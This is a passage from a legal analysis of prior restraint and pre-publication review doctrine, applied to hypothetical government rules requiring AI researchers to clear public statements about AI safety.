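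The test that lawyers now quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart agreed with the government that some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, and he rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture". Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas opposed all restraints on the press. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he would not approve an injunction, at least without clear and limited authority from Congress. He warned the newspapers that they might still face prosecution.

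In Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down an order meant to protect the right to a fair trial. After the murder of six people in a town of about 850, Nebraska's courts had ordered the press not to report confessions and other strongly incriminating facts until a jury was seated. Chief Justice Warren Burger considered the extent of the news coverage, whether other measures could reduce the harm, and how well a restraint would work. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart (1976)*, nothing in the record showed that alternatives such as moving the trial, postponing it or questioning jurors closely would have failed.

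Burger also used a formula from the appeals judge Learned Hand, who asked whether the gravity of a harm, discounted by its improbability, justified the restriction on speech. Hand's formula differs most from Stewart's test when a harm would be enormous but is uncertain, which is how many researchers describe the risks of advanced AI. A small chance of catastrophe might justify a restraint under Hand's formula but not under Stewart's test, which requires the government to show that the damage will surely follow. The Supreme Court has never chosen between them for cases about dangerous information.

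### The Freedman safeguards

An injunction at least begins with a judge. In a licensing scheme an official decides first, so the Supreme Court added rules of procedure. Ronald Freedman had shown the film Revenge at Daybreak at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him anyway. In reversing the conviction, the Court held that a scheme of this kind is valid only with these safeguards:

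1. Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either issue the license or go to court to stop the film. Any restraint before the court rules may only preserve the existing situation, for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.
2. The censor must start the lawsuit and prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
3. The courts must reach a prompt final decision, because even a mistaken refusal discourages people while it stands.

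Maryland's law had none of these safeguards. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who wanted to show a rejected film had to sue. In the only reported case that showed the timing, the first court ruling took four months and final vindication on appeal took six. The Court pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books as a better model. That procedure required a hearing one day after the parties had set out their positions and a ruling within two days of the hearing's end. In Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack (1968), the Court held that Chicago could not give its censors 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court.

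The censor's duty to sue matters because most speakers will not go to court on their own. The Court observed that an exhibitor may have too little at stake in any one film to pay for a long lawsuit. A researcher usually has even less money at stake in one essay.

Courts require all of these safeguards when an official judges the content of what someone wants to say, and fewer when the license depends on something else. In FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), which concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's lead opinion required a deadline and prompt judicial review. It did not require the city to start the lawsuit, because officials were checking general qualifications instead of judging particular films, and a business that cannot open without a license has a strong incentive to sue. Under Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), a content-neutral permit rule for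 events in a park needs none of the safeguards. A pre-clearance rule on AI safety would need them all, because it applies to speech on one subject and the approver decides whether a particular message may go out.

### A statute that orders pre-clearance

Suppose Congress requires every developer of advanced AI to adopt the hypothetical rule on AI safety statements from the opening section. The developer reviews the statements and pays a fine whenever an unapproved one is made public.

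Under the reasoning of the Skinner ruling, the government cannot escape the First Amendment by giving the censor's job to a company. The arrangement is arguably worse than Maryland's, because a company reviewer has an interest in burying embarrassing statements, and the company risks a fine for approving too much but no penalty for refusing too much. The rule sets no deadline and gives courts no role. It also sets no standard for refusal, and that alone would probably invalidate it under City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988).

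Government lawyers would look for a more lenient test. Courts give government more room to restrict its own employees, although a federal appeals court struck down a pre-clearance rule for city employees in Harman v. City of New York (1998). Courts also enforce secrecy agreements with people who have had access to classified information. But researchers at a private developer do not work for the government, and most have not signed such an agreement with it.

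Congress could fix the procedure by giving reviewers five days and requiring the Justice Department to sue if it wanted to block a statement, but the statute would still be vulnerable under the First Amendment. The Freedman procedure was designed to identify obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so a judge had only to decide whether the film was obscene. Brennan, who wrote Freedman, noted this difference in the Pentagon Papers case, where the material was protected speech and he thought even a temporary restraint unlawful. A judge would therefore need a much stronger reason to block a researcher's statement, probably one close to Stewart's.

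The researcher would easily win a challenge over the essay. It draws only on public sources, so blocking it prevents no identifiable harm, and a company's wish to speak with one voice is not a government interest. The researcher could publish without applying for clearance and challenge the statute afterwards, as Freedman did, but might still lose the job, because the developer could say it would have dismissed the researcher even without the statute.

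The researcher would probably win on the monitoring post too. The government could argue that revealing weak monitoring invites attacks, but without technical detail this is close to the conjecture that Brennan rejected. A judge following Burger's three factors would also ask why the developer could not improve its monitoring instead. Even if the researcher defeated the statute, they could still face a claim for damages under a confidentiality agreement.

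### The exploit post

The nearest precedent for the exploit post is United States v. Progressive (1979), a case about the hydrogen bomb. The Progressive, a magazine, was about to print an article in which Howard Morland explained how the weapon works. The defendants said the information was already public, but Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in western Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts while the case went on.

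Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. But the article contained concepts he did not find in the public realm, and he thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical documents, three to twenty years old. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had defined the secret data and banned its disclosure. His main reason was the "disparity of risk" between a mistaken ruling against the magazine, which would seriously infringe press freedom, and a mistaken ruling against the government, which could open the way to nuclear annihilation.

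This is a weak precedent. Other newspapers published the information, the government abandoned the case, and The Progressive ran the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The publication elsewhere also suggests the injunction would have failed Burger's test of whether a restraint would work.

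An exploit for an AI system would usually do far less harm than a hydrogen bomb, but the harm could come within hours, whereas a government that read Morland's article would still have needed a large industry and skilled scientists to build a bomb. The developer can also repair the flaw, so a judge could set the restraint to end when it is fixed. If the developer left the flaw open for months, the government's case for continued secrecy would be weaker.

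If the post contains computer code, a court must also decide how far the code counts as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to post an encryption program called Snuffle online, but US export rules required a license. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher found that they burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes her comparison of cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs.

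Less than five months after the ruling, on September 30, 1999, the full appeals court withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing (Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice, 1999). The government then loosened its export rules, and the rehearing never took place. Fletcher's opinion therefore binds no court, though its arguments can still be used. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. On that reasoning, working exploit code would get less protection than an explanation of the exploit in English.

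The government would have a fair chance of getting an injunction to delay a single post with exact instructions for attacking, say, software that hospitals depend on, until a repair was ready. A statute that covered those instructions by requiring researchers to submit all their writing for review, including essays, would have a poor chance of surviving. Its breadth could help the person who posted the instructions, because Freedman lets people challenge a licensing law even if a narrower one could have forbidden what they did.

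### Harm that nobody can undo

The best argument for advance restraint is that some publications do irreversible harm. Punishment after publication, which Blackstone's approach treats as adequate, cannot recall a working exploit, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who sincerely believes that publishing will save lives. The risk of irreversible harm is also a reason to prefer licensing to injunctions, since the government can rarely seek an injunction against a post it does not know about. White conceded in the Pentagon Papers case that the damage normally happens before the government has a chance to act.

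This is convincing for a recipe but much less so for a warning, because suppressing a warning can also do irreversible harm. If the monitoring post would have led a developer to postpone an unsafe release, blocking the post for six months could contribute to the accident the government fears, and the public would not know that someone had tried to warn them. Warren's order reflected this difference by restraining only the technical passages, which he said the public did not need to debate nuclear policy.

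Proposals to classify AI research the way the government classifies data on nuclear weapons raise the same problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are sympathetic to such controls but conclude that using classification to block publication would be a "classic prior restraint". They expect courts to demand hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and they find no clear precedent for restraining speech because of speculative risks, even existential ones. They probably overstate how firmly Stewart's test binds judges, because they present it as the whole Court's. They are more optimistic about requiring government approval before a company releases a model, because they think courts could treat safety tests as a limit on conduct.

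In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government now has better evidence from the Hugging Face attack and the weaknesses that AI models have found in cryptographic methods. But evidence that AI can do damage does not show that publishing a particular paper will cause any. A paper explaining how to break widely used encryption would come closest to meeting Stewart's test. Even then, the government would have to address the joint statement by OpenAI and Anthropic, which ruled out an immediate threat to the public.

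In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company shut the models down to comply. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, argues that the new controls raise the same free-speech concerns and lack clear and fair standards. Its constitutional argument is harder to make than Bernstein's, because the order restricted the use of a product and did not require anyone to get a license to publish an idea.

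Congress could give a pre-clearance statute a better chance of surviving in court by limiting it to technical details that let others exploit an unrepaired flaw capable of serious harm. Officials would have a few days to respond and would have to go to court to extend the delay, which would end when the developer fixed the flaw. The exploit post would need clearance, but the essay and the monitoring post would not. The government would still have to persuade judges to let it screen, in advance, the writing of people who never promised it secrecy, and the Supreme Court has approved advance screening for content mainly for films.

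## Pre-clearance rules for government employees

A government agency needs some control over what its workers say, so when it restricts their speech, judges weigh that speech against the agency's work instead of applying the usual strong presumption against prior restraints. Even under this test, which is easier for the agency to meet, appeals courts have struck down rules very similar to the example rule on AI safety statements. These cases protect employees of federal agencies, states, cities and public schools, but not employees of private developers.

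### How courts weigh an employee's speech

An Illinois school board dismissed Marvin Pickering, a high school teacher, for writing to a local newspaper to criticize how the board divided its money and what it had told taxpayers. In Pickering v. Board of Education (1968), the Supreme Court ruled for Pickering, although some of his facts were wrong. It said that judges must balance the employee's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. There was no evidence that the letter had disrupted the schools. The Court also considered the newspaper's readers, who would lose informed opinions about school spending if teachers feared for their jobs.

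Connick v. Myers (1983) excluded private grievances from the balancing test. Sheila Myers, a New Orleans prosecutor who was fighting a transfer, gave her colleagues a questionnaire about transfers, morale and their trust in supervisors, and her boss fired her. The Court held, by five votes to four, that nearly all the questions only extended her own dispute. One question, about pressure to work in political campaigns, did touch on a matter of public concern, but the Court still upheld her firing. An argument that advanced AI is dangerous would easily count as a matter of public concern, but a complaint that one's own team deserves more computing power might not.

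In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties, because they are not speaking as citizens. Richard Ceballos, a supervising prosecutor in Los Angeles, had concluded that a police affidavit contained serious misrepresentations and written a memo recommending that his office drop the case. His superiors went ahead with it and, he said, then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. Under the ruling, an agency can screen its own reports, press releases and official presentations as strictly as it likes. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that it was "perverse" to give employees a reason to speak publicly before they talk to their superiors.

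In Lane v. Franks (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Edward Lane had testified as a citizen, even though he had learned the facts at work. Lane ran a program for disadvantaged young people at an Alabama community college, where he found a state legislator on the payroll who did no work. He fired her and later testified against her under subpoena, and the college's president then dismissed him. Under the Court's test, speech about an employee's duties can still be citizen speech unless the speech itself ordinarily falls within those duties.

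United States v. National Treasury Employees Union (1995), usually called NTEU, concerned limits on future speech. Congress had barred federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. The plaintiffs included a mail handler who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The Court ruled for them, reasoning that a rule that deters many people in advance does more damage than punishing one employee, so the government must meet a heavier burden. It must show that the speech's "necessary impact on the actual operation" of government outweighs the interests of all the affected employees and their potential audiences. It must also show that the harms are real, not conjectural, and that the rule will reduce them directly and materially.

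Put together, these decisions form the Pickering/NTEU test for a pre-clearance rule:

1. If the rule covers only speech that is part of the employees' duties, the First Amendment does not limit it.
2. If the rule covers only private grievances, it is equally safe.
3. Otherwise the government must meet the NTEU burden.

At the third step, courts weigh the strict law of prior restraint as one factor in the balance. Under Freedman, a licensing scheme for the public is void if it has no deadline, but in a staff rule a missing deadline just counts against the agency.

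### Rosalie Harman's interview

The nearest real counterpart of the example rule is the one in *Harman v. City of New York* (1998), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In November 1995, six-year-old Elisa Izquierdo died, allegedly after a beating by her mother. Her death became a scandal because the city's child welfare agency had received numerous reports about her. ABC News approached Rosalie Harman, a supervisor at the agency, who gave an interview away from the office during her lunch hour. ABC broadcast parts of it without naming her. She said that the agency thought best of the workers who closed cases quickly, and that "there are lots of fatalities the press doesn't know anything about."

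In January 1996 the city told Harman it was suspending her for violating an executive order that required staff to send every media inquiry to the press office before giving out any information. She sued within weeks. The city reinstated her with back pay and later settled her claim for damages, but it kept a revised version of the rule. Staff had to refer all media contacts about "any policies or activities" of the agency to the press office, which decided whether anyone would speak and who. Another supervisor, Diane Stadler, joined the lawsuit. The city had not punished her, but she said the order kept her from speaking.

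The Second Circuit affirmed a ruling that the approval requirement was unconstitutional. It had three objections:

1. Employees will censor themselves. Critics of an agency naturally hesitate if they have to ask permission from the managers they are criticizing, so a rule of this kind silences even people who would have received approval.
2. The press office could delay. The orders set no time limit, and a comment on the news may be worthless a week later.
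3. The approver had no objective standard. The city said it would allow anything consistent with efficient operation, but officials could use so loose a test to choose between viewpoints. Criticism will also tend to look more disruptive than praise.

The city defended its rule mainly as a way to protect confidentiality. Federal and state laws require child welfare agencies to keep families' records secret, and the city's commissioner argued that punishing an employee after a leak comes too late to protect the child. Harman and Stadler conceded that they had no right to release such records. The judges agreed that confidentiality was a serious interest, since people may not report abuse if they expect their names to come out.

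The judges still rejected the defense because the city had no evidence that Harman's interview had harmed anyone. The city cited a few articles in which anonymous sources gave confidential details, but these did not show whether the sources were employees, let alone careless ones. In Snepp v. United States, by contrast, the CIA's director had testified without contradiction that unauthorized books made foreign sources less willing to cooperate. The orders were also far too broad. The confidentiality laws protect information about particular people, while the orders covered every policy and activity of the agency. The judges added that no court had upheld such an intrusive approval process for any purpose except national security.

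The city also wanted the chance to give employees extra information before an interview, but the judges dismissed this as mere convenience. Staff who wanted advice could ask for it, and the agency could publish examples of remarks that might lead to discipline.

The court left room for a "less burdensome" rule that covers somewhat more than legally confidential records, but did not draft one. Under its reasoning, the city could probably have required review of statements that draw on case files. The reviewer would need to decide within a few days and consider only one question, such as whether the text would identify a child or family.

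### Notice, approval and outright bans

Two years earlier, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had upheld a rule that looks much like New York's. The United States Information Agency, which oversaw the broadcaster Voice of America, required employees to submit speeches, articles and teaching materials on matters of "official concern" before publication. In Weaver v. United States Information Agency (1996), the majority accepted the government's narrow reading of the rule. Reviewers could tell an employee that a passage was inaccurate or might cause trouble, but they could not forbid publication or punish the employee for publishing over their objections. The majority said the rule would raise "serious constitutional issues" if reviewers had those powers.

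Judge Patricia Wald dissented, arguing that the whole purpose of the review was to make speakers cautious. She has a point, since anyone who publishes over the reviewers' objections has annoyed people who may influence their career. The Second Circuit later agreed with Wald that such review inhibits speech, but it could still distinguish Weaver because New York's press office had the power to refuse permission. In a later case about New York's police, the city replaced its approval rule during the litigation with one requiring officers to give notice of a speaking engagement and a written summary the next day. The Second Circuit declined to block the new rule because the city could no longer suppress or delay dissent.

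Under the Ninth Circuit's *Moonin v. Tice* (2017), rules requiring employees to give notice before speaking raise the fewest constitutional problems, rules requiring approval raise more, and bans on discussing a subject raise the most. The case concerned a February 2011 email in which Major Kevin Tice of the Nevada Highway Patrol forbade officers who handled drug-detection dogs to discuss the dog program directly with anyone outside law enforcement. They had to send anything they wanted to say up the chain of command, and a manager would pass it on "if deemed appropriate". Tice wanted to cut off Friends for K9, a private group he accused of meddling. Matt Moonin, one of the troopers, said the purpose was to hide problems including misuse of funds and unconstitutional searches.

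The court judged the email by its wording rather than by what Tice said he had meant, because the wording is what discourages employees from speaking. That wording covered opinions about dog training, whistleblowers' complaints and even conversations with friends and family. The email was harsher than a pre-clearance rule because even an approved message would reach the public only in a supervisor's words. The judges said that protecting investigations and controlling official messages were legitimate aims, but that the email was not tailored to either. As for the meddling, they wrote that efficiency gained by avoiding accountability "is not, in a democracy, a supervening value", and the record showed little more than outsiders trying to persuade legislators and the governor's staff.

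The Ninth Circuit also denied Tice qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He might have received immunity if he had required only notice rather than approval. Officials who adopt approval rules cannot be sure whether they will be immune. In 2005, another appeals court expressed "serious doubt" about a rule requiring staff of an inspector general's office to get approval before speaking to the press, but granted immunity because the law had not been clear in 2000.

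Courts have often upheld approval rules that cover a narrow subject. California may require its government attorneys to get permission before they practice law privately, and a sheriff may require deputies to get permission before they use their job title to endorse a product. A Milwaukee sheriff's confidentiality rule was upheld because it covered only "official agency business". Courts have mostly struck down rules that cover everything an employee might say about a department, and trial judges have rejected many such rules at fire and police departments. The example rule covers a whole subject, and the staff bound by it are likely to have better information on that subject than almost anyone else.

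### The immigration judges' case

None of these rulings has yet helped immigration judges, who are in the best-known current dispute over a federal pre-clearance rule. They decide deportation cases, but they are employees of the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review, not independent federal judges. Until 2017, they regularly taught and spoke at conferences with the agency's approval, as long as they added a disclaimer, according to the petition quoted in KJZZ's *Immigration judges ask SCOTUS to review U.S. policy* (2026).

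The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of Immigration Judges v. Neal* describes how the policy tightened. In 2017 the agency began to require approval for every public appearance judges made in a personal capacity. In 2020 it banned them from speaking in a personal capacity about immigration or the agency, and kept the approval requirement for other subjects. A 2021 revision kept both rules.

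The Supreme Court's *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (2026) describes the current policy as requiring judges to get a supervisor's approval for public speeches related to their duties, so that statements that seem to carry the agency's authority match its positions. The judges' association calls the policy a flat ban. The policy treats anything about the agency's programs, or about the subjects judges deal with, as official speech. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a judge can get approval to speak for the agency but not to speak about immigration as a private person.

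That definition looks like an attempt to bring the whole subject under Garcetti, where the First Amendment does not apply. It should fail under Lane, because a judge who explains immigration procedure one evening as a law professor's guest is not ordinarily doing a judge's job. No court has decided this question.

The association sued in July 2020. Its lawyers come from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University. Since then courts have argued only about where the judges must take their complaint:

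- In April 2022 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighboring states, ordered the case dismissed because the union had to use the procedure for labor disputes. Eleven days later a labor official revoked the union's certification, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge.
- In September 2023 the trial judge dismissed it again, under the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which sends most federal employees' complaints to administrative bodies.
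- In June 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived it. President Trump had removed the head of one of those bodies, the Office of Special Counsel, and two members of the other, the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board no longer had enough members to act. The court wanted the trial judge to find out whether the system still worked as Congress had intended.
- On May 26, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing argument.

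The Supreme Court's reason was procedural. The Fourth Circuit had ruled on a theory that neither side had raised. The association had accepted that the 1978 law sends covered claims to the board and had argued only that its own claims were not covered. The justices did not discuss the First Amendment and declined to hear the association's petition, which asked them to let federal employees go straight to court.

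Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, would have gone further, writing that the 1978 law left the trial court without power to hear the case and that the president's removals could not change what a statute means. In *Bonus 230*, the law professor Steve Vladeck writes that this opinion is far more consequential than the ruling itself. The opinion has only two votes, so it doesn't bind lower courts, but it shows them how at least two justices would vote.

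On August 19, 2026, the Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal, according to Eakin (2026), *4th Circ. Ends Immigration Judges' Free Speech Suit*. It did not rule on the free-speech claim. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the association may sue again. Instead, the association returned to the Supreme Court on November 17, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Immigration Judges Return to Supreme Court*. The new petition asks whether the judges can challenge the policy directly in a federal trial court. Even if the association wins on that question, courts would only then begin to consider whether the policy is constitutional, more than six years after the lawsuit began.

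### How a restraint can escape review

A federal employee who loses a job or suffers another serious penalty can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board and then to a federal appeals court. An employee who obeys a speech rule has no penalty to appeal, but can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which decides whether to ask the board to act. If the office does nothing, the complaint normally ends there without review by a judge.

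IBTimes UK's *Immigration Judges Challenge 2017 DOJ Speech Restrictions at Supreme Court* reports that, according to the petition, the Special Counsel asked the board for corrective action only once between fiscal years 2020 and 2025. *Immigration judges make First Amendment appeal to Supreme Court* (Gooding, 2026) quotes the petition's warning of a "First Amendment black hole". The association argues that a new administration could bar federal employees from even private speech about vaccines or gun rights, and that a court would review the ban only if an agency official allowed the case to proceed.

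An employee could also speak without approval, wait to be punished and then appeal. Law & Crime's *First Amendment group uses Trump admin's own filing against itself* reports that the association concedes this. But few people will risk their career on a test case. The better a rule deters speech, the fewer punishments there are to appeal, and the less likely a court is to review the rule.

The argument for the administrative route is that Congress wanted one system for federal workplace disputes instead of conflicting decisions from trial courts. In Elgin v. Department of the Treasury (2012), the Supreme Court applied that system even to constitutional claims. But the employees in Elgin had already lost their jobs, so they had something to appeal. Before Elgin, the NTEU plaintiffs went directly to a federal trial court, and the appeals court in Weaver allowed a direct challenge to the review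 rule and then considered its merits. If the Fourth Circuit's view prevails, federal employees may find it very hard to use the test that NTEU established.

City and state employees can challenge pre-clearance rules in federal trial courts under a statute that covers state and local officials, as Harman and Moonin did. Moonin could also seek damages from Tice personally, whereas federal employees generally cannot seek damages from individual officials under the Egbert ruling.

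### Whether a safety warning is part of the job

In the second of the four settings, a federal AI testing agency imposes the example rule on its own staff. The most similar real agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Commerce Department created from its AI Safety Institute in 2025. A court would first ask whether the rule reaches speech outside the staff's duties. It does, because it covers "any public statement about AI safety" by anyone who works there. The whole rule therefore faces the NTEU burden, even though it also covers some job speech.

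Whether speech is part of the job matters more when the agency punishes one researcher for one warning. A researcher who tests a model and reports to a supervisor that it is dangerous is speaking as part of the job, as Ceballos was when he wrote his memo in Garcetti v. Ceballos. The agency can shelve the report and transfer the researcher without violating the First Amendment, though a whistleblower statute may forbid the transfer.

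The essay is citizen speech because nobody at the agency asked for it, and covering the same subject as the employee's work does not by itself make it part of the job.

The monitoring post is a harder case. Under Lane, the post does not become job speech just because the researcher knows from work that monitoring is weak. The agency's best argument is that it pays the researcher to assess monitoring, so the post is an official finding sent to a different audience. That argument would be persuasive against someone whose duties include publishing the agency's findings or briefing reporters, but it is weak against an engineer who normally reports to a manager. In Moonin, the Ninth Circuit relied on its earlier view that statements to people outside the chain of command are unlikely to be part of an employee's duties.

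If the researcher's duties include warning software makers about flaws, a private notice to the maker is job speech, but posting the exploit publicly probably is not. Having the post treated as outside the job would help the researcher very little, because its danger would count heavily against it in the balancing test.

An agency could try to make its employees' speech about AI risks count as official by writing "informs the public about AI risks" into every job description. But the Court said in Garcetti that employers cannot restrict employees' rights with excessively broad job descriptions, and that judges should look at what employees actually do. The immigration judges' policy defines official speech for much the same purpose as such a job description, so a ruling on it would matter to any agency that employs experts on a disputed subject. Garcetti also left open whether its rule applies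 to scholarship and teaching, so a researcher who studies AI risk at a state university could also argue that the rule does not cover their work.

### What an AI testing agency could justify

The agency would have better evidence than New York City did. AI developers give testers access to unreleased models and technical secrets, and federal law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. As with the child welfare records, staff have no First Amendment right to release those secrets. Developers could also stop cooperating. If one withdrew access after an employee's unauthorized post, the agency could show actual damage, as the CIA did in Snepp, whereas the city could only speculate about it.

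The agency can also cite national security, which courts defer to more than any other reason for advance approval. Testers who learn how a model could help someone attack a power grid know things that are dangerous to publish. The agency could justify reviewing the exploit post on this ground alone, and perhaps the monitoring post if it described a particular company's system, but not the essay.

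The agency might also fear that people will mistake a researcher's opinion for an official finding. The Ninth Circuit thought this unlikely for ordinary troopers. The risk is greater for an expert assigned to evaluate a model just before its release, since investors and reporters could take a single remark as the evaluation's result. A disclaimer would solve most of the problem, as it did for the immigration judges before 2017, and the agency could forbid comment on an evaluation until it is finished.

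The example rule would probably fail, because it has the defects that the Second Circuit found in New York's orders. If Congress had written it, judges would defer somewhat more to the predictions of harm, but in NTEU the Court ruled against an act of Congress. A better rule would require review only of drafts that use unpublished test results or information from developers. Reviewers would have a few days and could object only to listed categories of information. Staff could publish anything else with a disclaimer.

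A researcher at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have a strong claim against a pre-clearance rule but might have to break the rule to get a court to hear it. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose main campus is in Maryland, where the Fourth Circuit's ruling against the immigration judges applies.

In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's central personnel office, asked for comments on a draft nondisclosure agreement that agencies could use for new and existing employees. The office's *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026) presents the form as a record of existing duties to protect non-public information, and it preserves disclosures that the law authorizes. The duties would continue after people leave government unless they get written permission, according to News From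 The States, a news service. It also quotes the president of the largest federal employees' union, who predicts that agencies will make the "optional" form mandatory and fire people who refuse to sign.

Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, objects that the agreement would act as a prior restraint and cause employees to censor themselves. The draft is narrower than the example rule because it covers information, not opinions. A researcher could sign it and still publish the essay, but would probably need permission for the monitoring post. The term "non-public" covers far more than the secrets that statutes protect. The agreement was still a proposal in mid-November. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge* that two House Democrats had introduced a bill to deny funds for completing it.

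### Contractors

The example rule also covers contractors, which matters because AI testing relies on outside specialists. Keen Umbehr hauled trash under contract for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and persistently criticized the county commissioners in letters and newspaper columns. They voted to end his contract. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing government work because of their speech. Courts apply the Pickering balance, adjusted for the government's interests as a customer. The Court did not decide whether people who are only bidding for a contract have the same protection.

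A contractor hired by the agency to attack models and report their weaknesses could rely on Umbehr if the agency ended the contract over the essay. The Supreme Court has not said whether the heavier NTEU burden applies to a rule that makes contractors seek approval in advance. That burden should apply, since such a rule discourages contractors from speaking just as it does employees. A contractor may also find it easier to reach a judge, because the 1978 law covers civil servants rather than contractors. The government might reply that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims.

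Most people who do contract work for the agency would be employees of a company. If the agency dropped a developer for criticizing it, the developer could sue under Umbehr. If the developer instead fired the critical researcher to please the agency, the researcher could not use Umbehr against the company and would have to prove that the agency had forced or jointly made the decision. A contract clause requiring the company to clear its staff's statements would provide much of that proof. The clause might also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2013) that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for. The company would be the natural party to challenge the clause, but it might not, because it could lose the agency's business and may welcome a reason to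 review what its researchers write.

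## Pre-publication review for people with access to classified information

In Harman, the Second Circuit noted that courts had accepted such an intrusive approval process only for national security. It was referring to pre-publication review, the government's pre-clearance system for people who have had access to classified information. The duty to submit writing usually lasts for life. An AI developer's researchers can be subject to this system if they work on a classified contract.

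An official may mark information Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Information about intelligence sources and methods may also be labeled Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which restricts it to people with special access.

### Who must submit what

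The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*, a 2021 petition that includes the appeals court's opinion, describes the rules of four agencies as they stood that year:

| Agency | What people must submit | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Texts that mention the CIA or intelligence activities, on subjects where the author had classified access | 30 days as a general rule, longer for long or complex texts |
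| Defense Department | Official department information on military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" | Authors should submit articles 10 working days before publication, and books 30 |
| National Security Agency | Texts that might contain classified or unapproved information | 25 days as a goal |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Anything that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days, "as priorities and resources allow" |

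The Defense Department's rule also covers contractors who have had access to its information and facilities. People with clearances also sign agreements directly with the government. Under Standard Form 312, the basic nondisclosure agreement, they promise never to give classified information to anyone without authorization. Someone who is unsure whether information is classified must ask an official before sharing it, but the form does not require people to submit everything they write for review. Form 4414, for people with access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), requires review of any text, including fiction, that describes activities related to SCI or that the author has reason to believe derives from it.

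Reviewers may send a manuscript to other agencies, and they tell the author which passages to remove. The author can appeal within the agency. Richard Immerman, a historian who had worked for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, appealed the cuts to his history of the CIA and eventually published about 80 percent of the deleted material.

An author who loses the internal appeal can sue, but their lawyer may have trouble getting access to the disputed text. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Courts can review CIA classification decisions, allow review by attorneys* (2002) describes a retired contractor who wrote a manuscript about Chinese nuclear weapons sites. A trial judge let his lawyer see the manuscript after a background check. In Stillman v. CIA (2003), an appeals court reversed that order and told the judge to first try to settle the classification question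 without the lawyer.

### What reviewers may remove

Victor Marchetti, a former assistant to the CIA's deputy director, was offering publishers an article and a book about the agency in 1972 when the government sued to stop him from publishing without approval. For the Fourth Circuit, Chief Judge Clement Haynsworth (1972), in *United States v. Marchetti*, upheld the review requirement on these conditions:

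- The CIA may withhold approval only for classified information that is not already public.
- It must answer within 30 days.
- The author may ask a court to review a refusal.

This protects authors less than Freedman protected film exhibitors, because the author has to start the lawsuit. Haynsworth also wanted judges to ask only whether the information was classified and whether it was already public, not whether it deserved classification. In Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby (1975), the same court let judges ask whether information met the criteria for classification, but told them to presume that officials had acted properly. The government first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, it cut the list to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, which suggests that the CIA was not prepared to defend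 many of its original demands.

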